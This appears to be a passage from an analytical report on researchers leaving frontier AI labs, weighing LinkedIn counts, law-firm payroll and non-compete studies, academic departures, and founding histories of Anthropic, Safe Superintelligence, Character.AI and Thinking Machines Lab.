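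Only 38 of the 112 had started a company. The other 74 listed a "stealth" role on their profiles, which usually means that someone is working on a startup they haven't announced. But some experienced researchers who use the label may be between jobs, or have an idea that never becomes a company. Among recent graduates of the leading American computer science programmes, SignalFire's 2026 report found that people were twice as likely to call themselves founders as the class of 2022, and attributed this to a shortage of entry-level jobs.

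Journalists have sometimes counted stealth roles together with companies. Chandler (2026), in *UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni*, reported 37 new startups in Britain and the rest of Europe. That total must include stealth roles, because Evertrace had found only 38 companies worldwide. Chandler also gave the period as the 12 months since the second quarter of 2025, whereas Tech.eu gave it as 18 months.

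Evertrace's list also includes three former interns, a former consultant and a recipient of a DeepMind scholarship, none of whom would appear in Zeki's figures. Many of the founders are not competing with DeepMind, since their companies work on such things as healthcare data and defence technology. The same list includes David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems and raised $1.1 billion for a new lab. Because the total of 112 counts all these founders equally, it can't be used to test the prediction that investors' money mainly helps famous researchers to found frontier companies.

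Evertrace's count also can't account for the missing 40% of Zeki's leavers. Some of the founders may have left DeepMind years ago, and Evertrace did not report how many people left in total over the same period. The 112 founders would be 11% of 1,000 leavers but 28% of 400. The count leaves out people who join a startup as employees, such as the senior researcher Wojciech Czarnecki, who followed Silver to his new lab.

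### What a profile can't show

LinkedIn profiles don't record why people leave. Jan Leike's move to Anthropic looks just like John Jumper's, although only Leike publicly criticized his employer when he left. Job titles don't help much, since "member of technical staff" can describe someone who makes models stronger or someone who looks for their flaws. Profiles also don't show whether a person resigned or was pushed out.

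Timing also makes leavers hard to track. In a deal worth more than $2 billion, Google brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models, along with part of the team at his startup, Character.ai. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that he left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI. A data company could count him as a founder, a DeepMind recruit or a DeepMind leaver, depending on the dates it picks. Tech.eu placed Czarnecki at Silver's lab in May 2026, but in August Nolan placed him at a different startup, Fundamental. Either he had moved again within months or one of the reports was wrong.

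Larger academic data sets have similar gaps. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records to map moves out of AI jobs from 2010 to 2022. They counted a move only if the person's next listed job was at a company with a different ultimate owner and both companies had their headquarters in the same region. Their data therefore exclude people who leave a lab and take no other job, transfer from DeepMind to another part of Alphabet, or leave an American lab for a French one.

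The study by Li and colleagues ends just as ChatGPT appeared, so it is mostly useful as history. The American companies at the centre of the network in 2022 were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. But the leading destinations changed quickly. Each year about 27% of the most central American companies in the AI network dropped out of the top tenth, compared with under 10% for other kinds of work. Anthropic's position as the main destination for DeepMind's leavers may be just as temporary.

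Stale entries are the most serious problem for a study of defection. A researcher who joins Anthropic will probably add the new job within weeks, but one who quits AI silently may leave the old entry alone for years, and a data company will keep counting that person as a DeepMind employee. Profile data therefore capture talent transfers more fully than silent defections, and 60% is probably too high an estimate of the share of all leavers who went to DeepMind's three rivals. Non-compete agreements cause a smaller error in the other direction, because a researcher waiting one out can look for several months like someone who has given up AI.

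### How many quit AI

Zeki's data on where leavers went puts a loose upper limit on the share who quit the field. If three rivals took 60% of DeepMind's visible leavers, at most 40% can have quit, and the real share must be smaller because Microsoft, startups and other AI employers took some of the rest. The limit is less reliable if people quit AI without updating their profiles. For example, if Zeki found 100 leavers and missed another 20 who had quit AI, up to 60 of the 120, or half, could have quit. The share could also be close to zero, because only a handful of lab researchers are publicly known to have left for work unrelated to AI.

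Existing records could narrow this range somewhat. Li and colleagues classified every job separately, so their method could identify people who moved from an AI job to one unrelated to AI, though it would miss those who took no job at all. A fixed list of names, such as a paper's byline or the signatures on a letter, would work better because it is set before anyone leaves, and someone can trace each person by asking them or their former colleagues. The 13 people who have left the AlphaFold2 team would be a manageable place to start.

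## Payroll and legal-change studies: what a startup costs the old employer

Career profiles show where people went, but not how much their departure hurt the company. Payroll records are more useful for measuring that, because they list what everyone earned and cover the old firm for years afterwards. There seems to be no payroll study of AI labs, and the most direct comparison between losing someone to a rival and losing them to a startup comes from American law firms.

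### Law firms and their payrolls

Every quarter, American employers send their state a list of employees and their taxable earnings for unemployment insurance. The Census Bureau links these lists into a record of who worked where and for how much. Campbell and colleagues used the records of legal-services firms in ten large states, covering more than ten years, to test their theory about what leavers can take with them.

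They counted a move when a person's highest-paying firm changed from one year to the next. If the new firm was new to the records, they counted the move as joining a spin-out. This includes the founders and everyone else the firm hired in its first year, so a paralegal who followed a partner out is counted the same way as the partner. They compared people at the same firm in the same year, so a bad year for the whole firm can't explain the differences they found.

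About 9.5% of employees changed employer each year, and about 1.3% went to a new firm, or roughly one in seven of those who moved. Higher earners were less likely to leave, but those who left were more likely to go to a new firm. For a 35-year-old man with 18 years of education and ten years at the firm, the chance of leaving in a given year was 5.8% if he earned $100,000 and 3.8% if he earned $300,000. If he left, the chance that he went to a new firm was 16.6% at the lower salary and 21.8% at the higher one.

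Multiplying these figures gives his yearly chance of leaving for a new firm, which was about 1.0% on $100,000 and 0.8% on $300,000. The better-paid lawyer was slightly less likely to join a startup, even though startups made up a larger share of the moves by people like him. This fits the prediction that the best-paid researchers seldom leave but often found companies when they do, and it gives labs no reason to fear that high pay creates more founders. The figures compare people on different salaries, so they don't show how a raise would change someone's chance of leaving.

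Some of these departures were dismissals, since large law firms push out junior lawyers who fail to make partner after six or seven years. Campbell and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at people with less than six years at the firm, and when they looked only at people whose pay had recently risen faster than that of similarly paid coworkers.

Law partnerships pay out almost all their revenue as earnings, so a firm's total payroll is a fair stand-in for its revenue. To measure what departures cost, the study compared each of 18,454 firms with itself in different years and checked whether revenue per employee was lower when more people had left over the previous five years.

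Each departure to a new firm was associated with a fall of $269 in revenue per employee, or $22,865 in total for an average-sized firm of 85 people. Departures to established firms had no detectable effect overall. The loss rose steeply with the leaver's pay.

| Leaver's yearly pay | Went to an established firm | Went to a new firm |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | Slight gain, on weak evidence | No clear effect |
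| $100,000 to $300,000 | No clear effect | About $193,000 less revenue |
| $300,000 to $5 million | No clear effect | About $1 million less revenue |

The amounts in the table are for an 85-person firm. At the sample's average revenue of about $63,000 per employee, such a firm takes in about $5.4 million a year. Losing one top earner to a startup was associated with losing nearly a fifth of that revenue.

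These figures come from a 2009 draft. In the published version, *Who leaves, where to, and why worry?* (2012), Campbell, Ganco and colleagues reached the same conclusions about who leaves, where they go and which kind of move does more harm. They advised managers to consider the risk of spin-outs when designing pay packages, above all for the strongest performers.

### How solid is the million dollars?

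The largest figure depends on very few people. On average, a firm had lost 0.002 people in the top pay band to new firms over the previous five years, which adds up to about 140 counted departures across the 70,130 yearly observations. Since one departure can count in up to five successive years, they may involve only a few dozen people.

Part of the loss also comes from taking a high salary out of the average. If someone earning $400,000 leaves an 85-person firm with average revenue, and nothing else changes, average pay among the remaining 84 people falls by about $4,000. This could account for a third of the estimated fall of about $11,800 per employee. But the same effect occurs when a top earner leaves for an established firm, and those moves showed no loss. Their margin of error runs from a loss of about $136,000 to a gain of about $278,000. A loss of $1 million is well outside that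 range, so the difference between the two destinations looks real even if its size is uncertain.

It is harder to show that the departures caused the losses. A partner may leave because a line of business is about to shrink, in which case revenue would have fallen anyway. Campbell and colleagues left out firms that were about to close, but that removes only the worst cases. However, lawyers who foresee trouble would presumably move to established firms too, and revenue did not fall after those moves.

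Campbell and colleagues also suggest that founders may be people whose talents other employers can't see. Such people have a low market wage, so their firm can pay them less than they are worth, and they can collect the difference only by starting a company. If many founders are like this, their old firms lose more than you would expect from the founders' salaries, and some of the extra damage comes from who founds companies rather than from the founding itself.

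The analysis also treats each leaver separately, so it can't distinguish a partner who left alone from one who took a whole team. It excludes firms that lost more than 20 people in one pay band to either destination in a year, because many of those cases were mergers. That rule would also exclude a mass walkout, which is the kind of departure a lab's managers might fear most.

A follow-up Census working paper, *What Do I Take With Me*, separates the size of the team that leaves from its experience. The distinction matters because an employer that loses five engineers to a startup loses their labor but can still use most of their knowledge, even while the startup uses it too.

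### Disk drives, lasers and star analysts

In studies of other industries, spin-outs tend to be strong competitors, but the results differ on how long the old employer suffers. Ganco, Kaul and Raffiee (2018), in *A General Theory of Employee Entrepreneurship*, cite research by Rajshree Agarwal and co-authors on disk-drive makers, in which spin-outs were about a quarter of the startups and were more likely than other startups to survive.

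One reason is that founders bring technical knowledge with them. Campbell and colleagues cite Klepper and Sleeper's work on laser makers as evidence that founders take technologies they came across at the old firm. They also cite Wezel and co-authors, who studied accounting firms and argued that people who leave to start a firm can reproduce their old employer's routines there. A recruit at an established firm has to fit in with its existing routines.

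Fairchild Semiconductor lost employees to a competing startup within a few years of its own founding. Gordon Moore, one of the eight researchers who had left Shockley's laboratory to start Fairchild, recalled that a colleague named Baldwin left with a group of people to found the competitor, Rheem, and that they took "the 'recipes' for manufacturing we had developed". Shockley's company and Fairchild both eventually closed or became marginal, while the industry around them thrived. When Moore later started Intel, he made it extremely hard for employees to leave and start companies.

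Fairchild is famous partly because its story ended badly, but disk-drive makers did better. According to Gjerlov-Juel, McKendrick and co-authors found that these firms suffered when employees left to start their own companies but recovered within a few years, and that some even improved their technology relative to competitors. By contrast, Phillips found that Silicon Valley law firms were more likely to close after a senior lawyer left to found a firm. This may be because a disk-drive maker keeps its factories and patents when an engineer leaves, whereas a law firm can lose its clients, though two industries are too few to be sure.

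The new employer can also lose out if the person it hires performs worse than expected. Boris Groysberg and co-authors studied star stock analysts on Wall Street and found that their performance usually fell after they changed firms and stayed lower for years. Analysts who brought colleagues along or joined a firm with better resources mostly avoided this decline. Much of what had looked like individual talent apparently depended on the analyst's colleagues and resources. The same could be true of a researcher whose best ideas came from arguing with a particular team. If so, founders and rival labs would have a reason to recruit in groups.

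Departures can also help the old employer. *Let them go?* argues that when people leave for better positions, potential recruits conclude that the firm is a good place to begin a career. An AI lab whose former staff raise a billion dollars may find it easier to hire ambitious graduates, at least for a while. A revenue comparison like the one for law firms would not show that this benefit came from the departures.

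### When the law makes leaving harder

All these comparisons are weakened by the fact that people choose whether to leave. Changes in the law partly solve this problem because they make leaving harder for some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to any one person's plans. Economists call this a natural experiment, and changes in the law on non-compete agreements have provided several.

In 1985 Michigan began to enforce non-competes, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared the change in how often inventors switched jobs there with the change in other states over the same period. To use invented numbers, if the share of inventors who moved each year fell from 10% to 8% in Michigan and from 10% to 9.5% elsewhere, the new policy would account for 1.5 points of Michigan's two-point drop.

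"Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment" found that enforcing noncompetes reduced moves between employers, even after allowing for the troubles of Michigan's car industry. The effect was strongest for inventors whose skills were specific to their firm and for those who worked in narrow technical fields. Both groups have few possible employers outside their own industry, so a contract that bars them from joining competitors leaves them few other jobs. Many frontier AI researchers are in the same position.

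The main weakness of this evidence is that it uses patents to track people. In *Knowledge Diffusion, Employee Mobility and Entrepreneurship*, Agarwal considers Census records better than patents for measuring job moves, because patent data can show moves that never happened, miss real ones and get the dates wrong. For example, an inventor who changes jobs and never patents again appears not to have moved.

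Non-competes also affect whether people start companies. *Noncompete Covenants* (Samila and Sorenson, 2011) studied American metropolitan areas from 1993 to 2002. When the local supply of venture capital rose, the number of new firms, patents and jobs grew more in states that restricted non-competes than in states that enforced them.

Samila and Sorenson used changes in venture capital that came from endowments' investment returns, because investors might have been sending money to places where startups were about to boom anyway. Endowments with good returns have more to invest, whatever local engineers are doing. The result matters for the prediction that money for computing power will produce more frontier startups, since investors' money can only create a spin-out if the people they want to back are free to leave.

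Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara (2014), in *Enforcing Covenants Not to Compete*, compared spin-outs in states that enforce non-competes strictly and states that enforce them leniently. They used law firms as a check, because courts don't enforce non-competes against departing lawyers in any state. If strict states also had fewer new law firms, something other than non-competes must have caused that part of the gap between states, and they could subtract it.

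States that strictly enforced non-competes had fewer spin-outs, but those that did appear were larger and more likely to survive. The published version, *Screening Spinouts?*, covers 5.5 million new firms and attributes this pattern to strict enforcement deterring weaker founders more than strong ones. Maryland Smith Research (2017) adds that spin-outs in strict states tended to come from smaller parent firms. Counting spin-outs therefore exaggerates how much competition a non-compete prevents, because the blocked companies are disproportionately those that would have stayed small or failed.

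Gerald Carlino, however, found that the same Michigan reversal had no effect on the rate at which new firms appeared. Today's General Counsel summarises his paper, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, in *Enforcing Noncompetes Creates Startup Jobs, Study Concludes* (2023). His finding may not contradict that of Starr and colleagues. Most new firms are not spin-outs from a competitor, and a non-compete doesn't stop an accountant from opening a restaurant, so a drop in same-industry spin-outs could easily go unnoticed in a count of all new firms. Carlino's finding is harder to reconcile with Samila and Sorenson's, because they also counted new firms in general, although they measured how those firms responded to extra venture capital.

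For the old employer, an enforceable non-compete looks like a cheap way to guard against the losses that law firms suffered, though it may still be bad for invention. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, 2023) examined changes in state law and found that stricter enforcement encouraged firms to spend more on research, as its defenders expect. But inventors moved less, fewer new businesses formed, and patenting fell overall. Reinmuth and Rockall (*Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, 2023) also found a fall in innovation, with the largest effect on the most novel patents. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might count that in favour of non-competes, though they slow safety research too.

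Non-competes don't restrict people who quit the field, so they could in principle lead some people who would have moved to another company in the field to quit it instead, at least temporarily. None of these natural experiments tested that, because none tracked people who moved into unrelated work.

### Professors who left for industry

The closest evidence from AI is about an earlier wave of departures, when companies hired professors away from universities. For *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022), Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn for AI professors in North America who took a job at a company or founded one between 2004 and 2018. They found 211, of whom 149 joined companies and 62 founded AI startups. Google and DeepMind together hired 22 of them, more than any other employer.

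Seventy of these professors kept a university position. The number of departures per year rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. An updated count by the same economists, reported in the AI Index (2021), shows a fall from 42 departures in 2018 to 33 in 2019.

Gofman and Jin studied what happened to the students. They identified 504 graduates of 84 universities who finished their last degree between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI startups. For each university and year, they calculated the share of AI professors who had left over the preceding years. They compared each university with itself over time, adjusting for trends that affected all universities.

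An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a quantity typically varies) in tenured professors' departures was associated with about 5% fewer AI founders among later graduates. Those who did found companies raised about 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million on average. Departures of junior professors had no clear effect.

Gofman and Jin think the students lost knowledge they would have needed as founders. The results support this, since the effect was strongest for professors who worked on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, and for those at the ten leading computer science departments. The effect appeared among master's and doctoral students but not clearly among undergraduates.

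They concede that they could not assign professors to leave at random, and they consider several other explanations:

- The university or its city may have been in decline. But graduates of the same universities founded as many startups in other areas of information technology as before, and 87% of the AI founders set up their companies in a different city.
- The best students may have gone elsewhere once the professors left. Gofman and Jin traced 424 doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships and found no drop in their numbers at the affected universities. They had no similar measure for master's students.
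- Professors may have hired their students, who then had no reason to start companies. Recent departures should have mattered most in that case, but the number of founders fell mainly after departures four to six years before graduation.

The timing argument is weaker than it looks for doctoral students. Gofman and Jin treat departures four to six years before graduation as happening before the student arrived, which is true for a two-year master's degree. But a doctorate often takes five years or more, so many doctoral students would have been at the university when the professor left. Some might have followed the professor to a company and finished their degree from there.

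The funding result is also suspiciously large. The average university in the sample had about seven AI professors. If one tenured professor left a department that size, the three-year average departure rate would rise by nearly five percentage points. By Gofman and Jin's estimate, a rise of that size four to six years before graduation would cut students' later funding by almost 60%, which is hard to believe for the loss of one professor. The estimate may be reasonable for larger departments, where a single departure changes the average much less, but it shouldn't be applied to small ones.

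Some findings changed as the data improved. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, drawing on the first draft, reported that the losses also affected undergraduates, but in 2022 the effect on them was no longer statistically significant. The main result held, and Gofman and Jin (2024) published it in the *Journal of Finance* with the same preferred explanation.

There is fairly good evidence that departing professors reduced the number of AI founders, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The startups were mostly far from the frontier, in areas such as retail, sleep therapy and the early detection of breast cancer. Still, the result implies that if people leave a lab because they want AI to slow down, then go back to a university and teach deep learning well, some of their students will probably found AI companies.

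Gofman and Jin also found that startups founded by people with only a bachelor's degree raised $9.3 million on average in their first large funding round, compared with $16.1 million for those with doctorates and $19.8 million for professors. Investors could be funding reputation, but the gap could also arise because professors have better technology.

### From law firms to AI labs

Law firms are a good guide to AI labs in one respect, because the lawyers in the payroll study were about as free to leave and compete as a researcher in San Francisco. Non-competes don't bind lawyers anywhere in the United States, and California, where several of the leading labs are based, doesn't enforce them against anyone.

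AI labs differ from professional firms mainly in what leavers can take with them. A partner who starts a firm may bring clients, and the old firm immediately loses their fees. Most ChatGPT subscribers have never heard of the researchers who trained it and won't cancel when one resigns. A lab that loses a researcher should therefore see little immediate change in revenue. The damage would come later, if the lab's next model was worse than it would have been or a competitor's was better. Campbell and colleagues also expected departures to matter less to high-tech companies than to professional firms.

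In AI, the importance of computing power may also reverse the finding that employees who leave for startups do more harm than those who leave for established competitors. If a researcher knows how to train the same model with 10% less computing power, a rival lab that spends $10 billion a year on computing would save $1 billion, while a startup that spends $500 million would save $50 million. A client is worth roughly the same to a law firm of any size, but this kind of knowledge is worth more to a company that spends more on computing. A lab worried about trade secrets should therefore probably fear a researcher joining a large rival more than one founding a small company.

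The strongest argument that a spin-out hurts the lab is that founders can take a team with them, as some of the semiconductor inventors Ganco studied did. If ten colleagues follow a founder out, the lab loses people as well as knowledge, and it may not be able to replace them quickly. How much a spin-out hurts a lab probably depends less on the founder than on how many people follow and whether investors fund enough computing power for the group to compete.

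The dollar figures don't transfer to AI labs. Campbell and colleagues' method assumes that a departure lowers revenue per employee by the same amount at firms of any size. For a company with 4,000 employees, as OpenAI had in 2025, their figure for a top earner would imply a loss of about $47 million, only because the company has 47 times as many people as the average law firm. Large companies can usually absorb a departure more easily than small ones, so the method is least reliable for the companies of most interest here. Their measure of revenue wouldn't work at a lab either, because labs pay people largely in shares and spend enormous sums on chips.

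When a lawyer moved to an established law firm, the old firm's revenue per employee didn't measurably fall, apparently because it could replace the lost labour. Revenue per employee did fall when lawyers left for new firms, to which they could more easily take clients, colleagues and ways of working.

If AI labs resemble the firms in these studies, a researcher who quietly quits the field will hurt the lab less than an equally able one who founds a competitor. Payroll records can't test this directly, because people disappear from them when they stop working for an employer. This prediction is also less likely to hold for the rare researchers whom a lab can't replace.

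## Company histories: researchers who founded startups

Company histories describe why founders left their old employers and what happened to the founders afterwards. Payroll records don't show either, though they can suggest how much a spin-out hurts the old employer. The histories draw on interviews, news reports and stock-market filings, so they depend heavily on founders' own explanations and on which startups reporters find interesting.

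Disputes over safety and governance at OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Yann LeCun left Meta and David Silver left Google DeepMind to pursue their own technical ideas. The founders of Character.AI wanted to sell a product that Google wouldn't release. Thinking Machines Lab and Discovery Loop are harder to classify because their founders made no public complaint when they left.

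### How Anthropic split from OpenAI

In 2020 Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela led safety and policy. They left at the end of that year with several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, and started Anthropic in early 2021. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, counts seven founders, all from OpenAI, and reports that they wanted a company that more clearly put safety first. According to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, their dispute with OpenAI was partly about how quickly to release frontier models.

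Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he left OpenAI because he disagreed with how it was going about selling AI. He rejected some popular explanations, including that he had left over the company's deal with Microsoft or because he objected to selling AI at all, since he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He thought it was more productive to leave with people he trusted and try his own vision than to keep arguing with someone else's. If a more careful company did well, he reasoned, its rivals would have to copy it, an idea he calls a race to the top. In Hirschman's terms, he gave up on voice, hoping that competition from outside would achieve more.

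Daniela Amodei has emphasised that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against the public good. On the day its shares began trading, she told CNBC that this idea "spoke" to the founders when they set the company up.

The siblings gave these accounts years after the split, when Anthropic's reputation for safety had become commercially valuable. Messages written inside OpenAI in 2020 would be better evidence of what the argument was about.

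### From $124 million to a stock-market listing

Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021. Its chatbot, Claude, went on sale in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $4 billion in July 2025 and had passed $9 billion by January 2026. The company told investors to expect more than $50 billion by the end of July. Shortly before it filed to go public, it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time.

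Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. The shares closed their first day at $97.17. Huamani puts the company's value at the close at $1.75 trillion, while Cameron puts it at $1.27 trillion. Cameron also reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. Under the lower closing value, the shares would have had to pass $150 to reach $2 trillion, so $1.75 trillion is more plausible.

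Anthropic's seven founders have kept a great deal of control. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A company whose initial members are the founders holds that share. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the directors.

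The trust could legally replace the board's majority if Anthropic became reckless. OpenAI's board also had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but it gave way within days after most of the staff sided with him. By Cameron's figures, Anthropic's employees held options and other share awards worth more than $270 billion at the end of the first day, which would give them a strong financial reason to resist trustees who wanted to slow the company down.

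### A more careful lab or another competitor

People who think the split made AI safer can point to a decision that cost Anthropic money. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, but gave up the chance to be first and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This restraint didn't stop OpenAI from starting a commercial race that November. In March 2023, Anthropic explained that it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed.

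Anthropic may also have influenced its rivals. In September 2023 it published a policy that tied the development of stronger models to safety tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months. However, governments were also pressing all the leading labs for such policies.

More recently, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and criticised it publicly, Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and for independent evaluators inside the labs. When trading opened in November, he promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe.

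The case that Anthropic has sped up the race starts with how fast it works. Huamani cites a report by the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. Amodei told CNBC that it was as if Anthropic had been driving at 60 miles an hour and could now drive at 200, but was choosing to drive at 90 and use the rest of the gain for safety. By his own analogy, the more careful lab is still moving 50 percent faster than before.

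Anthropic's finances also make slowing down difficult. The company has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). The whole public offering raised less than a fifth of that, and some of the money went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Anthropic will need large and growing revenue to pay these leases, and a long delay to a new model would put that revenue at risk.

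Anthropic could be more careful than OpenAI and still have sped up the AI race. Whether its founding did more good than harm depends on what the founders would otherwise have done, which a company history can't show. If they had quit the field, OpenAI and Google would have had one fewer strong competitor. If they had stayed, OpenAI would have kept some of the people who built GPT-3 and might have advanced faster. Critics of Anthropic are usually thinking of the case where the founders quit, and its defenders of the case where they stayed.

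Each of the Amodei siblings was worth nearly $23 billion after the first day of trading. They and the other founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, but the pledge is voluntary.

### A lab that tries not to sell anything

Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is the clearest attempt to build powerful AI without the commercial pressures Anthropic faces. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he and the rest of the board tried to remove Altman. He raised $1 billion that year and reportedly another $2 billion in 2025, when the company's reported valuation was $30 billion (Fortune, 2025).

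The company had not released a model as of January 2026. With no customers to serve, it can spend its computing power on research and take as long as it likes, provided investors keep funding it. Daniel Gross, one of its three founders and its first chief executive, left for Meta in 2025.

### Betting on a different technology

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in human-written text. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks this will never give a machine a good understanding of the physical world. His startup, AMI Labs, builds "world models", which learn from video and other sensor data. These models predict a compressed description of what will happen next instead of every detail. If someone pushes a cup off a table, for example, the model should predict that it will fall and probably break, but it needn't predict where each fragment will land.

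AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026, with LeCun as its executive chairman.

David Silver spent nearly 13 years at DeepMind, where he led work on AlphaZero, a system that learned chess and Go by playing millions of games against itself, without copying human games. In a 2025 essay with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, Silver argued that AI systems will soon have learned most of what they can from human data and will need to learn from their own experience. Nolan reports that Silver's London startup, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its first round at a valuation of $5.1 billion. It's uncertain how far Silver's approach will extend beyond games, because scientific and commercial problems often lack the clear measure of success that a game has.

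Changes at DeepMind may also have pushed some researchers out. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had made internal review stricter and introduced a six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". These changes are a serious loss for researchers whose standing depends on published work, even if the pay is excellent.

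A founder's later work is better evidence of a technical disagreement than the reasons they gave for leaving. LeCun and Silver are both spending investors' money on the approaches they argued for, at some risk to their reputations. If either had trained an ordinary chatbot instead, his technical explanation for leaving would look like an excuse.

Their approaches may also suit their budgets. Axios estimated in late 2025 that training a frontier-sized model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and could soon cost nearly $1 billion. At that price, the money Silver raised would pay for only a few training runs, before any salaries. Founders with less computing power than the labs have good reason to look for a method that doesn't require as much.

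### Character.AI and the licence-and-hire deal

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google that the company declined to release. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters. Shazeer later said that large companies worried too much about their brands to launch anything fun. He objected mostly to Google passing up a commercial opportunity. In 2023 investors put $150 million into Character.AI at a valuation of $1 billion.

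Google rehired both founders of Character.AI in August 2024 through a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company pays to use a startup's technology and hires its founders and best researchers without buying the startup. Investors get money from the licence fee, and the remaining staff keep their jobs at a company that has lost its leaders. Google hired about 30 of Character.AI's roughly 130 employees in the deal, which was worth more than $2 billion.

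Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals in the same year, also with startups founded by people from frontier labs. Microsoft paid about $650 million to license technology from Inflection and hired most of its staff, including Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind. Amazon hired the leaders of Adept, whose chief executive, David Luan, had been a vice-president at OpenAI. Because the buyer doesn't acquire the company, such deals can close faster than a takeover and may avoid a merger review. Britain's competition authority still treated the Inflection deal as a merger, though it approved it.

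These deals make founding a company less risky for researchers, so the labs have given their own staff a reason to leave. Someone who thinks their lab undervalues them can leave and raise money, and if the startup struggles, a lab may pay far more to get them back than it would have paid to keep them.

Shazeer left Google again 22 months after he returned. Chang (2026), in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*, reports that he left in June 2026 to research model-building methods. By then he was a vice-president and one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

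Character.AI faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its chatbots. In November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats with its characters, and in 2026 it went bankrupt.

Losing its founders may have weakened the company, but the lawsuits would have hurt it even if they had stayed.

### Smaller companies with specific products

Many people who left OpenAI to found startups have no public quarrel with it. Angela Jiang, an early product manager there, leads Worktrace AI, which observes people at work to automate business tasks. Axios reports that her investors include Nick Turley and Jason Kwon, both OpenAI executives at the time. William Fedus, a former OpenAI researcher, leads Periodic Labs, which applies AI to science.

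Miles Wang left Harvard to join OpenAI in March 2024. By July 2026, he was leaving to found a drug-discovery company. *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was in talks to raise about $200 million at a $2 billion valuation, before the company had a name or a product. Several OpenAI researchers planned to follow him. The company may look for new uses for drugs that regulators have already approved, which would let it skip years of early safety testing. Wang disputed the figures and the description of the company but did not provide his own.

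If the figures are roughly right, investors will fund people much less famous than Silver or LeCun. That is some evidence against the prediction that startup money goes mostly to well-known researchers, although a well-known employer can make up for a lack of personal fame. Fortune wrote in 2025 that the OpenAI name by itself attracted venture capital.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer and, for a few days during the attempt to remove Altman, its interim chief executive. She resigned in September 2024, saying she wanted time and space for her own exploration, and announced her startup, Thinking Machines, in February 2025. Contrary Research, which studies private companies for investors, lists her priorities as helping people adapt AI to their own needs, laying better foundations for more capable models, and practising open science.

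Murati spoke at length about governance only later. In June 2026, she reflected on Altman's firing and argued that AI had too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). She may have left OpenAI partly for that reason without saying so, or she may have reached the conclusion afterwards. Counting only the reasons founders give on the day they leave would miss any motives they disclose later.

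By February 2025 Murati had recruited about 30 researchers, 20 of them from OpenAI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left for Anthropic months earlier, became her chief scientist. In July 2025 the company raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, which Kahn and Goldman call the largest first round in Silicon Valley's history.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, soon offered to buy the company, but Murati declined, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. Meta then approached more than a dozen of her researchers, who all refused at first. The co-founder Andrew Tulloch reportedly turned down a package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, but he accepted a job at Meta in October 2025. A month later, Soumith Chintala, who co-created the widely used AI software PyTorch, left Meta for Thinking Machines.

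In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. The two companies gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's departure. Murati reportedly told her staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, told her staff that Murati had fired him after he said he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI didn't share the concerns about his ethics. Simo also said the hiring had been under way for several weeks. Each company had reason to favor its own account, and nobody has published evidence that would settle which is right.

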